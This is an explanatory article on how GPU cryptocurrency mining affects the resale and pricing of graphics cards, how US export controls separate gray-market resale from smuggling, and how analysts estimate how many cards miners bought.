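# Cryptocurrency mining, gray-market resale and the limits of controlling where GPUs end up

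## How graphics cards are sold, mined on and resold

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw video game graphics, and most people still encounter them on graphics cards, which are circuit boards that carry a GPU and its memory and plug into a PC. Industry reports call these cards add-in boards. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design nearly all of the GPUs on them.

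Since about 2010, gamers have competed for graphics cards with people who mine cryptocurrency and people who train and run AI models. Miners have several times bought enough cards to empty the shops and push prices far above the manufacturer's suggested price. Since 2022 the United States has also restricted which countries may buy the most powerful GPUs, so who ends up with a chip is now a legal question as well as a commercial one.

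### One chip, three uses

A GPU works out the colours of the millions of pixels on a screen. The calculations are short, roughly the same for each pixel and independent of one another, so the GPU spreads them across thousands of small processing cores. That layout suits any job that splits into many similar, independent pieces. Nvidia opened its GPUs to such jobs in 2006 with CUDA, a platform for writing non-graphics programs. Most of an AI model's computing time goes to matrix multiplication, multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, and a GPU can work on many entries of the result at once. Cryptocurrency mining also suits GPUs because it consists of repeated guesses that don't depend on one another.

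Miners mostly chose gaming cards because they were cheap. Investors who later sued Nvidia alleged, in a complaint reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), that the company's GeForce gaming cards did mining computations quickly and cost a fraction of what its scientific chips did. Gaming brought in 52.8% of Nvidia's revenue in early 2017, according to *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp* (Fletcher and Sanchez, 2023), an appeals court ruling in the same lawsuit that takes its facts from the investors' complaint. In the year to January 2026, gaming made up about 7%, or $16.0 billion out of $215.9 billion, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*. Nearly all the rest came from larger GPUs and networking gear for data centers.

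### How mining pays

A cryptocurrency is a digital token tracked on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. No bank is in charge, so the network needs a way to decide who adds the next batch of transactions, called a block. Under proof of work, computers compete to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the block and receives new coins.

To attempt the puzzle, a miner's machine attaches an arbitrary number to the contents of the block and runs them through a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a scrambled number of fixed length. The miner wins if the output is below a target. Otherwise, the machine changes the arbitrary number and tries again. Nobody knows a shortcut, so a miner's chance of winning depends on the number of attempts per second, called the hash rate.

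Two rules then settle the payout. The software pays a set number of coins per block, and it keeps adjusting the difficulty of the puzzle so that blocks arrive at a set average pace, however many machines join. The network therefore hands out a nearly constant flow of coins, and each miner can expect a share in proportion to hash rate:

expected coins per day = (miner's hash rate ÷ network's hash rate) × blocks per day × coins per block

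If a network pays out 1,000 coins a day to 10,000 identical cards, each card earns an average of a tenth of a coin a day. If a price rise leads miners to add another 10,000 cards, each card earns a twentieth, and the network still produces 1,000 coins a day. These figures don't account for electricity costs. Because individual earnings depend on luck, most miners join pools, which split the winnings according to work done.

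The largest real test of this arithmetic came on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum, then the main coin for GPU miners, abandoned proof of work in the Merge. Miners had to find another coin or switch off. Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023) tracked where the hash rate went in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*. On Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot with nearly the same puzzle, it rose from about 50 trillion attempts per second to 308 trillion in eight days. The number of new Ethereum Classic coins issued did not rise to match, so once the difficulty had caught up, a card already mining there could expect about a sixth as many coins as before. Five months later, the surviving GPU coins paid roughly one-eighth as many dollars per unit of work as Ethereum once had, but at least 12% of Ethereum's old mining power was still mining them.

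### Why Bitcoin mining left GPUs and Ethereum mining stayed

Bitcoin's puzzle uses a hash function called SHA-256, a short, fixed sequence of logical operations that needs almost no memory. A chip maker can therefore fill a chip with copies of that one circuit and leave out the rest of a GPU's circuitry. Such a single-purpose chip, called an ASIC, makes so many more attempts at the puzzle per unit of electricity that GPUs cannot compete. However, an ASIC is nearly worthless for anything else, while a miner who quits can sell a graphics card to a gamer.

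The changeover was already under way during the first big rush for graphics cards, in late 2013. Bitcoin ASICs were on sale by then, and many of the cards went to mining Litecoin, a Bitcoin offshoot whose puzzle required more memory and for which ASICs were not yet available. The investors' complaint is therefore probably too simple in tying the rush to Bitcoin.

Ethereum's designers deliberately built in that kind of obstacle. Its puzzle, Ethash, is memory-hard: each attempt fetches 64 pieces of data of 128 bytes each, or 8,192 bytes in total, from scattered places in a table of several gigabytes. Memory speed therefore limits the number of attempts a card can make. Nvidia's RTX 3090, a top gaming card of 2020, moves about 936 billion bytes a second, enough for some 114 million attempts a second. The analyst Peddie puts the card's actual rate at 120 to 130 million in *Crypto-mining's half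 a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*, a little over the calculated limit because miners ran the memory faster than its rated speed. An ASIC maker would have had to buy much the same memory and so had little to gain. Some Ethash ASICs did reach the market, but Kiffer and colleagues judged that they never became prominent.

So a rise in the price of Bitcoin does not, by itself, make a graphics card worth more to a miner. It takes a coin with a puzzle that GPUs are good at, and after the Merge no such coin was large enough to matter much until Pearl, which launched on 27 April 2026. Pearl miners run matrix multiplications in place of ordinary hashing, and only on Nvidia GPUs. The idea is that one pass through the chip can serve a paying AI customer and earn coins as well. Philpot (2026), in *Pearl (PRL)*, found the mechanism sound but noted that most miners were running AI computations nobody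 had ordered. (Philpot works for Luxor, a mining-services company that has been taking enquiries about Pearl.)

The estimated daily revenue of an RTX 5090 quickly fell from $33.80 to $17.19 as rented machines joined the network, according to Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026), although the coin's falling price must explain some of the drop. By mid-June the network was equivalent to 320,000 RTX 3090 cards and GPU rental costs were up 38%, according to a study reported by Uko (2026) in *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*. The power figure in that title works out at exactly 350 watts a card, the 3090's official rating, so both figures appear to be conversions from the network's computing power, not measurements of physical cards.

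### From the chip designer to the buyer

Nvidia owns no chip factories and sells few of its gaming GPUs directly to users. For a typical gaming card, it designs the chip and pays a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan, to make it. Contractors then package and test the chip. Nvidia sells the finished GPU to a board maker such as Asus or MSI, which adds memory, voltage regulators and a cooler. The board maker sells cards in bulk to a distributor, which supplies the retailers that sell them individually to customers. AMD's GPUs reach buyers in much the same way. The industry tracks both the chip designer's sales into this channel, called sell-in, and final buyers' purchases from it, called sell-through.

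Nvidia knows its own sell-in exactly and follows sell-through closely. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in 2015 that the company watched sell-through "literally every day", as Fletcher and Sanchez recount. But Nvidia can't tell from sales counts who bought the cards or why. It booked every GeForce card as gaming revenue, including those that went to miners. In the annual report that accompanies its *Proxy Statement for the 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), Nvidia acknowledges that it cannot estimate the effect of mining on demand "with any reasonable degree of precision".

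A company can know that miners are buying its graphics cards heavily without being able to measure how much they buy. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that during two quarters of Nvidia's 2018 financial year, the company had information indicating that mining was a significant factor in the growth of its gaming sales.

Further down, each party knows its own customer and little beyond. The board maker sees distributors' orders and, later, warranty claims. The distributor knows which shops are ordering more than usual. The retailer has the buyer's name, payment details and delivery address. It might get suspicious of an order for two hundred cards, but it can't tell whether a single card is going into a home PC or a mining rack. The channel's records stop at that sale, so if the first buyer resells the card, the only trace may be an online listing.

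By the time a shortage doubles a card's street price, Nvidia and AMD have already sold the GPU. Peddie argued in 2021 that the channel was collecting the increase and that speculators were collecting even more.

Hardware for AI data centers is sold through server makers instead of board makers, and sometimes with no middleman. Nvidia divides these buyers into direct customers, who pay it, and indirect customers, who buy through direct customers. Two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of its revenue in the year to January 2026. Nvidia's sales by country don't show where the chips are, because it sorts revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. Customers headquartered in Taiwan, mostly companies that build servers, brought in $42.3 billion that year, but Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-center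 portion was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

A GPU's use can also change without a sale. Most of the Pearl rush used cards that miners rented by the hour from cloud marketplaces, so sell-in and sell-through figures would not have shown the switch to mining.

### Gray market, diversion and smuggling

People use these terms loosely for any hardware that ends up somewhere its maker did not intend, but the terms refer to different acts with very different legal consequences.

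The gray market is the resale of genuine products outside the channels the maker authorised. In early 2021 speculators used bots to buy graphics cards from shop websites the moment they appeared. Peddie found the cards on eBay at almost exactly twice the retail price. The cards were genuine, and in most places nobody broke a law. Nvidia complains about the gray market mainly because resold cards compete with its new ones and make demand harder to forecast.

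Diversion is the movement of a product to a buyer, place or use other than the one declared at sale. A customer in a computer shop doesn't declare anything, so the nearest equivalent is the licence for the software that runs the card. On 1 January 2018 Nvidia changed the GeForce licence to bar the cards from corporate data centers, with an exception for "blockchain processing". A company that trained AI models on GeForce cards in its data center therefore broke the licence and risked at most a contract dispute, while mining Ethereum on the same cards was allowed.

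Smuggling is diversion that breaks an export control or customs law. An export control forbids selling listed goods to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses, or requires a government licence to do so. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has needed a US licence for export to China since the October 2023 rules. A trader who bought one in a Los Angeles shop in 2024 and posted it to a customer in Shenzhen without a licence would have broken US law, even if the card was genuine and the customer wanted it for games.

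The trader would need no licence for the same resale if the parcel went to Munich, or if it had gone to Shenzhen in the summer of 2023, before the rule applied. China does not enforce American export controls, so a dealer in Shenzhen who sells the card over the counter may commit no offence under Chinese law, even though whoever shipped it out of the United States broke American law.

For chips above certain performance thresholds, the 2023 rules also cover companies whose parent is headquartered in China, wherever the companies themselves are. The list of chips also keeps changing. In April 2025 US officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20, a data-center chip, to China, and in August they granted some licences. Judging a particular resale therefore requires knowing the chip, its destination, the buyer's ultimate owner and the date.

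### Main dates

- **2013–14:** Miners drive AMD cards to as much as three times their usual price, then sell them off cheaply when coin prices collapse.
- **2017–18:** Ether, Ethereum's coin, passes $1,400 in January 2018 and miners buy Nvidia's gaming cards in bulk; the slump that follows leaves the channel overstocked.
- **2020–22:** Ether climbs again, to about $4,000 in May 2021, while the pandemic disrupts supply and cards resell at double the retail price.
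- **15 September 2022:** The Merge ends mining on Ethereum.
- **October 2022:** The United States publishes controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, having restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 in August.
- **October 2023:** The controls widen to more chips, the RTX 4090 among them, and to more countries.
- **May 2026:** Pearl sets off a new rush of GPU mining, mostly on rented cards.

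## Working out what a graphics card is worth to a miner

Before buying a card, a miner wants to know what it will earn, what its electricity will cost and how long it will take to pay for itself. Adding the coin price and the electricity bill to the earlier formula for expected coins gives:

daily profit = (h ÷ H) × B × P − 24 × W × c

payback time in days = C ÷ daily profit

The symbols are:

- h: the card's hash rate
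- H: the whole network's hash rate, in the same units
- B: the coins all miners together receive in a day, including transaction fees
- P: the price of one coin in dollars
- W: the card's power draw in kilowatts, so that 24 × W is its daily use in kilowatt-hours
- c: the price of a kilowatt-hour in dollars
- C: the price the miner paid for the card

*Correct Cryptocurrency ASIC Pricing* (Yaish and Zohar, 2020) uses nearly the same expression for profit but sets its minimum at zero, because a miner can switch off a machine that would lose money. The formula leaves out pool and software fees, which are usually a percent or two of income. A bigger weakness is that the payback figure assumes the coin price and the network's hash rate will stay at today's levels.

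### The RTX 3080 in the summer of 2021

Nvidia's RTX 3080 had a list price of $699, but shops almost never had one. Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, found that unused cards sold for an average of $1,661 on the resale site StockX between 3 June and 1 September 2021. The mining website Minerstat estimated the card's hash rate at 97.88 million attempts a second and its revenue at $11.75 a day. Before electricity costs, the card would therefore pay for itself in 141 days at the resale price or 59 days at list price.

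Electricity affects a card's value to a miner less than one might expect. Tom's Hardware measured a tuned 3080 drawing 234 watts in *How to Optimize Your GPU for Ethereum Mining* (2021). American households paid an average of 13.72 cents per kilowatt-hour that year, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *During 2021, U.S. retail electricity prices rose at fastest rate since 2008* (2022). At that rate, the card cost 77 cents a day to run around the clock.

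| Case | Revenue per day | Profit per day | Payback at $1,661 | Payback at $699 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring electricity | $11.75 | $11.75 | 141 days | 59 days |
| After electricity | $11.75 | $10.98 | 151 days | 64 days |
| Coin price halves | $5.88 | $5.10 | 325 days | 137 days |
| Network hash rate doubles instead | $5.88 | $5.10 | 325 days | 137 days |
| Both happen | $2.94 | $2.17 | 767 days | 323 days |

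Halving the coin price or doubling the network's hash rate halves a miner's revenue. Either change slightly more than doubles the payback time, because the electricity bill stays the same. The rest of the PC draws another 50 to 80 watts, which lengthens payback by at most four days if the miner runs only one card.

With the network unchanged, Ether's price would have had to fall about 93% before a 3080's electricity cost more than the coins it earned. Owners therefore had reason to keep mining through almost any slump, unless they could make more by selling the card. A fall in Ether's price mattered much more to someone deciding whether to buy a 3080.

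The $11.75 figure comes from a single day, 2 September, when Ether was worth about $3,790. Wilson compares it with a card price averaged over three months, during part of which Ether was near $2,000.

The reading also looks high for the day it was taken. Ethereum was issuing about 4.93 million new coins a year to miners, or 13,500 a day, according to *How The Merge impacted ETH supply*, a page on the project's website. Fees added roughly 2,100 a day in August, based on the monthly total in The Block's *Ethereum mining revenue held up in August after EIP-1559* (2021). For a 3080 to earn the 0.0031 Ether a day that Minerstat reported, the network's hash rate could have been only about 490 trillion attempts a second. The Block's *Ethereum hash rate sets all-time high as price surges* (2021) gives a low of 465 trillion in July and 747 trillion on 2 November. If the rate was about halfway between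 the two by early September, at 600 trillion, the card earned about $9.65 a day and would have taken 187 days to pay for itself.

### When the network keeps growing

Miners usually face steady network growth, which is harder to calculate for than a one-off doubling. *Valuation of Crypto-Currency Mining Operations* (Berengueres, 2018) accounts for it by reducing the card's revenue each day. If the network grows at a daily rate g, revenue on day i is the first day's revenue divided by (1 + g) to the power i. The miner adds up the daily revenue, subtracts the cost of electricity, and looks for the day when the total passes the price of the card.

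Berengueres used growth of 0.45% a day as a fast case. The Block's figures for July to November 2021 give about the same rate, although some of that growth was probably machines restarting after China banned mining earlier in the year. At that rate and a constant coin price, the 3080 bought for $1,661 takes 284 days to pay back instead of 151. The delay is smaller for a card bought at list price, which takes 77 days instead of 64, because growth has less time to reduce its earnings.

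Starting late also reduces what a miner earns. Suppose a second miner pays the same $1,661 but gets the card running 30 days later. The card earns about 13% less on each day of operation than the first miner's card did at the same point, and the miner needs roughly 520 days to recover the purchase price. Revenue is shrinking so fast by then that the card barely covers its cost.

Berengueres prefers to measure a miner's return in coins, since anyone who can afford a card could buy coins and hold them instead. Measured this way, an eight-card Ethereum rig costing $6,756 never recovered its price at 0.45% daily growth and Amsterdam electricity rates. A miner who counts in dollars can easily miss this when the coin's price is rising, because the rig looks like a good investment even though holding coins would have done better.

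### When the coin price sets the card price

The payback formula takes the price of the card as given. Wilson turns it around to ask what the price should be. Suppose anyone can buy a card and start mining. As long as a card will earn more than it costs, miners keep bidding for cards and the price rises. The bidding stops when there is no profit left:

(h ÷ H) × B × P × T − C = 0

which gives

C = (h ÷ H) × B × P × T

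T is the number of days the buyer expects to mine. Wilson ignores electricity and resale value, and assumes today's Ether price is the best available forecast of its future price.

If the coin price rises 10% and nothing else changes, the card price should also rise 10%. If miners set the prices of several cards, those cards should all cost the same per unit of hash rate, because C ÷ h equals B × P × T ÷ H, and none of those terms depends on the card.

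Miners don't set the price of every card, though. The price depends on the marginal buyer, the one who would drop out first if the price rose slightly. If gamers will pay more for a model than it could earn by mining, the marginal buyer is a gamer. The card then costs what that gamer thinks it is worth, and a small move in Ether doesn't change the price. Such a card will also look expensive per unit of hash rate.

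Tom's Hardware's *Best Mining GPUs Benchmarked and Ranked* (2021) compared the eBay prices of 30 cards that February with what each could earn from mining. Twenty-five of them would have paid back their price in 111 to 150 days, although they sold for anywhere from $359 to $1,593 and some were more than three years old. Gamers' tastes are unlikely to have produced such a narrow range, which suggests that mining income strongly influenced these prices. But AMD's RX 6800, 6800 XT and 6900 XT sold for $1,018, $1,312 and $1,570, even though all three mined at about 64.5 million attempts a second because they had the same memory. A miner had no reason to pay the extra $552 for the top model, so the people who did were presumably gamers.

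### Testing the model on StockX prices

If the model is right, only the cards that are cheapest per unit of hash rate should follow Ether's price. Wilson tested this on four Nvidia cards, using prices from StockX because it sells only unused cards and checks each one before delivery. He used a regression to compare each card's daily percentage price change with Ether's over 90 days, from 3 June to 1 September 2021, then repeated the regressions with data up to 4 December, for a total of 184 days.

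| Card | Resale price per million attempts a second | Change in card price with a 1% rise in Ether, June to September | Same, June to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | $16.97 | 0.22% | 0.15% |
| RTX 3060 Ti | $17.05 | 0.19% | 0.03%, not significant |
| RTX 3070 | $17.85 | 0.05%, not significant | 0.03%, not significant |
| RTX 3090 | $19.05 | 0.08%, not significant | 0.04%, not significant |

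The summer results match the predicted order. The two cheapest cards for mining moved with Ether, and the other two showed no statistically significant link to it.

The size of the effect fits the model much less well. If miners set a card's price, it should rise by 1% when Ether rises by 1%, but the 3080's price rose by only about 0.2%. Wilson's figures give a plausible range of roughly 0.07% to 0.37%. One likely reason is that buyers and sellers don't reprice a card every time Ether goes up for a day.

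Monthly figures suggest a slower and larger price response. *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?* (Harper, 2022) reports that Ethereum mining income per unit of hash rate fell 47% from May to June 2021. The 3080's price fell 11% in June and another 16% in July, about 25% in all. The 3070's price also fell about 25%, although Wilson found no daily link for that card that summer.

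The split between "miners' cards" and "gamers' cards" is probably less sharp than the regressions suggest. The estimate for the 3070 is too imprecise to rule out a response as large as the 3080's. The 3070 also cost only 5% more than the 3080 per unit of hash rate, and Ether rose from around $2,000 in July to above $3,000 in August. Under the model, a rise that large should have made miners the marginal buyers of the 3070 too.

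Wilson suggests that the link weakened towards December because Ethereum's developers were then planning to end mining in the first half of 2022. That is plausible, but the bare model doesn't produce it. Cutting T lowers the price of a card, yet a 1% rise in Ether should still raise that lower price by 1%. The explanation works if buyers also count on reselling the card:

C = (h ÷ H) × B × P × T + V

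where V is what they expect to get for it afterwards. As T shrinks, mining income becomes a smaller part of the price, so Ether has less to act on. Harper's data fit this version: in the summer of 2022, with the Merge approaching, card prices kept falling even while mining income recovered.

The regressions also have low R-squared values. The highest of the four was 0.077, for the 3080, which means ether's daily moves accounted for about 8% of the variation in the card's daily price changes. The rest came from other influences and from noise, such as which few cards happened to sell that day.

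Neither the 8% nor the 0.22 is the share of the 3080's price that was due to mining. A regression on daily changes can't detect a premium that stays constant. If miners had pushed the card up by $600 before June and kept it there all summer, the regression would find no link with Ether, even though $600 of the price was due to mining. Conversely, if resellers adjust their asking prices whenever Ether moves, the two will be correlated even if few miners are buying. Wilson's 90 days of data are decent evidence that some buyers or sellers of the 3080 were watching Ether, but they don't show how much of the $962 gap between list and resale price was due to miners.

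### Why miners' demand moves so abruptly

The same free-entry reasoning gives the number of machines that miners will want to run. Garratt and van Oordt (2020), in *Why Fixed Costs Matter for Proof-of-Work Based Cryptocurrencies*, derive it for identical machines that never wear out:

number of machines = (P × B) ÷ (daily running cost of a machine + daily cost of the capital tied up in it)

If hardware costs stay the same, the number of machines mining a coin rises in proportion to its price. Suppose a million cards are mining a coin and its price rises 30%. Miners now want another 300,000 cards, on top of what gamers would buy anyway. Once they have them, they stop buying, even if the coin stays at its new price. Miners' demand for new cards therefore depends more on how fast the coin's price is rising than on how high it is.

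Someone with a gaming PC can download the software and start mining the same evening, and everyone uses much the same online calculators, so a rise in the coin price makes cards look attractive to many people at once. In January 2018, when Ether first passed $1,000, PC Gamer's *Hang onto your graphics cards, as cryptocurrency mining spikes GPUs prices* calculated that most cards would pay for themselves in under three months, even at inflated prices.

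When coin prices change, the hash rate responds more slowly than the desire to mine, presumably because miners must first find cards and set them up. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation for Bitcoin's Price* (2025) cites several studies in which changes in hash rate follow changes in coin price by one to six weeks. Mueller (2023), in *Essays in Blockchain Economics*, estimated the long-run relationship between the two for Ether from 2015 to 2019 and found that the hash rate closed about 1.2% of any gap from that relationship per day. At that pace, about half the gap remains after eight weeks. Until it closes, cards already running are unusually profitable, which is why miners will pay well over list price to avoid waiting.

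Their arrival then reduces the income that attracted them. By the formula, a 3080 earned about $6.90 a day at the July 2021 low in hash rate, with Ether near $2,000. On 2 November, with Ether at $4,465, it earned about $9.10 (assuming fees at their August level). The coin price had more than doubled, but the card's income had risen by only about a third. The same thing happened to Pearl miners in 2026. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) found that those who rented an RTX 3090 were roughly breaking even by June.

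Buying a card at the height of a boom is less risky because the card has other uses and can be resold. A miner who pays $1,661 for a 3080 and expects to resell it for $699 has only $962 to recover, which takes 88 days after electricity costs, instead of 151 days for the full price. A miner who buys the card at list price and can resell it for the same amount risks very little.

Resale value also makes miners quicker to leave. In Garratt and van Oordt's model, a miner keeps mining after the coin price falls until selling the machine is more profitable than running it. They cite an estimate that equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of Bitcoin mining. If so, a miner whose machine has no other use will keep mining through any price fall of less than two-thirds. If the machine can be resold for half of what it cost, some miners will start selling after the price falls by one-third.

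Mueller's results are consistent with this. Bitcoin's hash rate, which comes from ASICs, rose when it was low relative to the coin's price but showed no significant tendency to fall when it was high. Ether's hash rate adjusted in both directions at about the same speed. Mueller also found that Ether's response became lopsided after Ethereum ASICs went on sale in 2018, and takes this as further support. This evidence is less convincing because those ASICs never made up much of the network.

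Miners can depend least on a card's resale value when they most need it, because a fall in the coin's price gives them all a reason to sell at the same time. Harper found that the 3080's price fell 60% between August 2021 and August 2022. A fall of that size from Wilson's $1,661 average would leave about $660, a little under the original list price.

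## Estimating how many cards miners bought

Wilson's regressions suggest that miners influenced the prices of some cards, but they don't measure how many cards miners bought. No register records who mines, so analysts have to infer the number. They can compare graphics card shipments with PC shipments, work backwards from the computing power on a coin's network, or look at what chip companies report. For the 2020–22 boom, published estimates range from about 700,000 cards a quarter to more than two million.

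### Comparing cards with PCs

Jon Peddie's research firm has tracked graphics card shipments since 1985. It watches the attach rate, which is the number of graphics cards shipped as a percentage of PCs shipped. Someone who builds a gaming PC usually buys one card for it. A mining farm buys thousands of cards and hardly any PCs, so it pushes the attach rate up. Peddie treats the cards above the normal rate as mining purchases:

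cards bought by miners = (actual attach rate − normal attach rate) × PCs shipped

miners' share of cards = 1 − (normal attach rate ÷ actual attach rate)

The method needs figures for card and PC shipments, plus a judgement about what the attach rate would have been without mining.

For the first quarter of 2021, Peddie estimated that miners and speculators bought about 25% of cards, or 700,000 high-end and midrange cards worth $500 million. If 700,000 is a quarter of the total, the industry shipped 2.8 million such cards. The estimate comes to $714 a card, which looks low because average selling prices that quarter were $1,358 for high-end cards and $1,062 for lower-tier ones, according to figures from Peddie's firm quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze*. At those prices, the 700,000 cards would have cost between $740 million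 and $950 million.

The estimate that miners bought 25% of cards is harder to reproduce. Peddie reports that the attach rate had fallen to 25% and then jumped to 50%. If 25% was the normal rate, miners took half of all cards, or 1.4 million. For miners to have taken only 25%, the normal rate would have to be 37.5%. Peddie measures against a long-run trend rather than the latest low, which may explain the difference, but he doesn't give the trend's value for that quarter. With the actual rate at 50%, each percentage point added to the normal rate lowers the miners' share by two points.

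There is no obvious normal rate because the attach rate has been falling for decades. It was 100% in the 1980s and about 34% in 2014, then reached as much as 70% during the 2016–18 boom. A normal rate of 34% implies that miners bought 51% of cards at that peak, while a rate of 25% implies 64%.

A fall in PC sales can also look like mining. Suppose the industry ships 2.8 million cards every quarter, and PC shipments drop from 7 million to 5.6 million. The attach rate rises from 40% to 50%, and the formula assigns 560,000 cards to miners even though nobody has bought an extra card. PC shipments did drop in early 2021. Gamers who put a new card in an old PC also raise the rate. Many wanted to upgrade then because AMD and Nvidia had just released much-improved cards.

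A shortage causes the opposite error. When factories can't make more cards, miners' purchases leave fewer for gamers, so total shipments don't change and the attach rate doesn't rise. Peddie accepts that the shortage made his model less precise in 2021 than in 2017. The model also counts a speculator's purchase as mining even if the card ends up with a gamer, and it misses casual miners, who bought a card for their PC and mine when the PC is idle.

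### Dividing up the network's hash rate

The hash-rate method starts from the mining itself:

number of cards = network's hash rate ÷ average card's hash rate

Anyone can calculate a network's hash rate from the difficulty of its puzzle and how often blocks arrive. The average card's hash rate is much less certain, because nobody knows what mix of cards miners use.

The number of cards behind Ethereum's November 2021 record of 747 trillion attempts a second depends heavily on which card is typical:

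| Typical card | Attempts a second per card | Cards on the network |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 1060 (2016) | 22.5 million | 33.2 million |
| RX 6800 (2020) | 64.5 million | 11.6 million |
| RTX 3080 (2020) | 97.9 million | 7.6 million |

These figures need several corrections before they can be used to estimate sales. ASICs supplied a small part of the hash rate. If that part was 10%, graphics cards made the remaining 672 trillion attempts a second. Many of those cards were old. If half were as slow as a GTX 1060 and half as fast as an RX 6800, the average card made 43.5 million attempts a second, and the network had about 15.5 million cards. Miners would have bought the faster half, about 7.7 million cards, new during the boom. Estimating one company's sales also requires subtracting its rivals' cards. If Nvidia made 69% of the new cards, its share in one estimate for 2017, it supplied about 5.3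 million.

These inputs are assumptions, and the most important is the mix of old and new cards. If old cards supplied half of the GPU hash rate, rather than making up half of the cards, the network had about 20 million cards, only 5.2 million of them new.

An analyst can avoid guessing how many old cards were in use by counting only the increase in hash rate over a period. But the hash rate can rise without miners buying cards. Ethereum's rose by 282 trillion hashes per second between July and November 2021, equivalent to 2.9 million RTX 3080s, but that probably included machines restarting after China's ban. The method also misses cards bought to replace broken ones, because they don't increase the hash rate.

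Casual miners also inflate the estimate, because a gaming PC that mines overnight adds to the hash rate even if its owner bought the card for games. Cards mining other coins are missing unless the analyst adds those networks. In 2021, Nvidia began limiting how fast its new gaming cards could mine Ethereum. According to CRN's *Nvidia Reports Record Gaming, Data Center Sales As Intel Preps New GPUs*, 80% of the GPUs sold between May and July that year had the limit. Dividing the hash rate by the speed of an unrestricted card therefore gives too few cards.

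### Why 10% can be more than 25%

Analysts at Bitpro Consulting estimated that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on GPUs in the 18 months to March 2022. Tom's Hardware doesn't explain how Bitpro arrived at this total, but it shows how to turn the money into a share of supply:

- $15 billion ÷ $1,056, the average price of a desktop card in 2021 = 14.2 million cards
- 14.2 million ÷ 73.55 million desktop GPUs shipped = 19%
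- 14.2 million ÷ roughly 147 million desktop and laptop GPUs = 10%

The last step assumes that the industry ships as many discrete GPUs for laptops as for desktops. The 10% is a fair estimate of miners' share of all GPUs, but miners took 19% of the desktop cards, for which they competed with gamers. The count also depends on what miners paid. They bought 10 million cards if they paid an average of $1,500, or 20 million if large farms negotiated the average down to $750.

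Bitpro's 10% works out at 2.4 million cards a quarter, more than three times the 700,000 behind Peddie's 25%. The percentages can't be compared directly because Peddie divided by high-end and midrange desktop cards only, while Tom's Hardware divided by every separate GPU, including cheap ones and laptop chips that few miners wanted. As a share of desktop shipments, which averaged 12.3 million a quarter over the 18 months, Peddie's estimate is about 6% and Bitpro's is 19%.

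Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in how many cards miners bought. Peddie's estimate covers January to March 2021, while Bitpro's period includes the months when Ether's price and Ethereum's hash rate set new records.

Ethereum's hash rate gives a rough check on both estimates. At the pace Peddie estimated, miners would have bought about 3 million cards between October 2020 and the start of November 2021. Even if all of them had been RTX 3080s, they would have supplied only 40% of the record hash rate. Older cards and ASICs would have had to supply the rest, which suggests that Peddie's figure is too low to represent the whole boom.

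At the pace Bitpro estimated, miners would have bought 10.3 million cards by then. If older cards and ASICs supplied a third of the hash rate, the new cards would have averaged only 49 million attempts a second, well below an RX 6800. That is possible, since many miners bought cheaper models or cards with Nvidia's limit, but Bitpro's figure still looks high. The true number is most likely between the two.

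### What Nvidia's own figures leave out

Nvidia launched a line of mining-only cards in early 2021 and reported its revenue from them separately. Its 2022 financial year ran from February 2021 to January 2022. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia’s Q1 FY22 results* gives $155 million for the first quarter, and CRN gives $266 million for the second. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* gives $105 million for the third quarter, $24 million for the fourth and $550 million for the full year.

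Nvidia's figures for mining-only cards are the only ones in this section that come from sales records, but they cover a small part of what miners bought. Nvidia booked those cards under "OEM and Other", while any GeForce cards that miners bought are included in its $12.46 billion of gaming revenue for that year. The mining-card figures also exclude AMD cards.

The quarterly figures aren't a reliable guide to the trend either. Revenue from mining-only cards fell 61% between the second and third quarters, while Ethereum's hash rate rose about 60% from its July low to its November record. Nvidia had expected $400 million from these cards in the second quarter and blamed the shortfall on lower mining profits, according to a transcript of its earnings call in Statementdog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2022 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

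Estimating the number of cards from the revenue requires prices, which Nvidia didn't publish. In *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, Xing (2025) divided the $550 million among five models using their approximate market prices, which ranged from $650 to $4,500. The result is between 460,000 and 640,000 cards, depending on the mix of models. The true number is probably higher, because Nvidia would have received less than the market price for any card it sold through a middleman.

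### A hash-rate estimate in court

The most closely examined estimate of miners' purchases covers the previous boom. Investors who sued Nvidia for playing down its sales to miners hired the Prysm Group, an economic consulting firm, to estimate those sales. Their complaint, as reprinted by the U.S. Supreme Court, includes enough detail to repeat the calculation.

Prysm used Ether, Zcash and Monero, the three most popular coins mined on GPUs. For each coin, it subtracted the previous quarter's highest hash rate from the current quarter's highest, then divided the increase by the hash rate of a GTX 1060, the Nvidia card that gave miners the most hash rate for their money.

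| Coin | Hash rate added, May 2017 to June 2018 | Attempts a second per GTX 1060 | Cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ether | 269 trillion | 22.5 million | 12.0 million |
| Zcash | 714 million | 300 | 2.4 million |
| Monero | 990 million | 390 | 2.5 million |
| Total | | | 16.9 million |

Prysm estimated that Nvidia made 69% of these cards, or about 11.7 million, and earned $150 from each, which comes to about $1.75 billion. Prysm's published total is $1.728 billion, and the difference of about 1% may come from rounding. Nvidia had reported $602 million from an earlier line of mining-only cards. Prysm subtracted that and concluded that the remaining $1.126 billion was revenue from gaming cards sold to miners.

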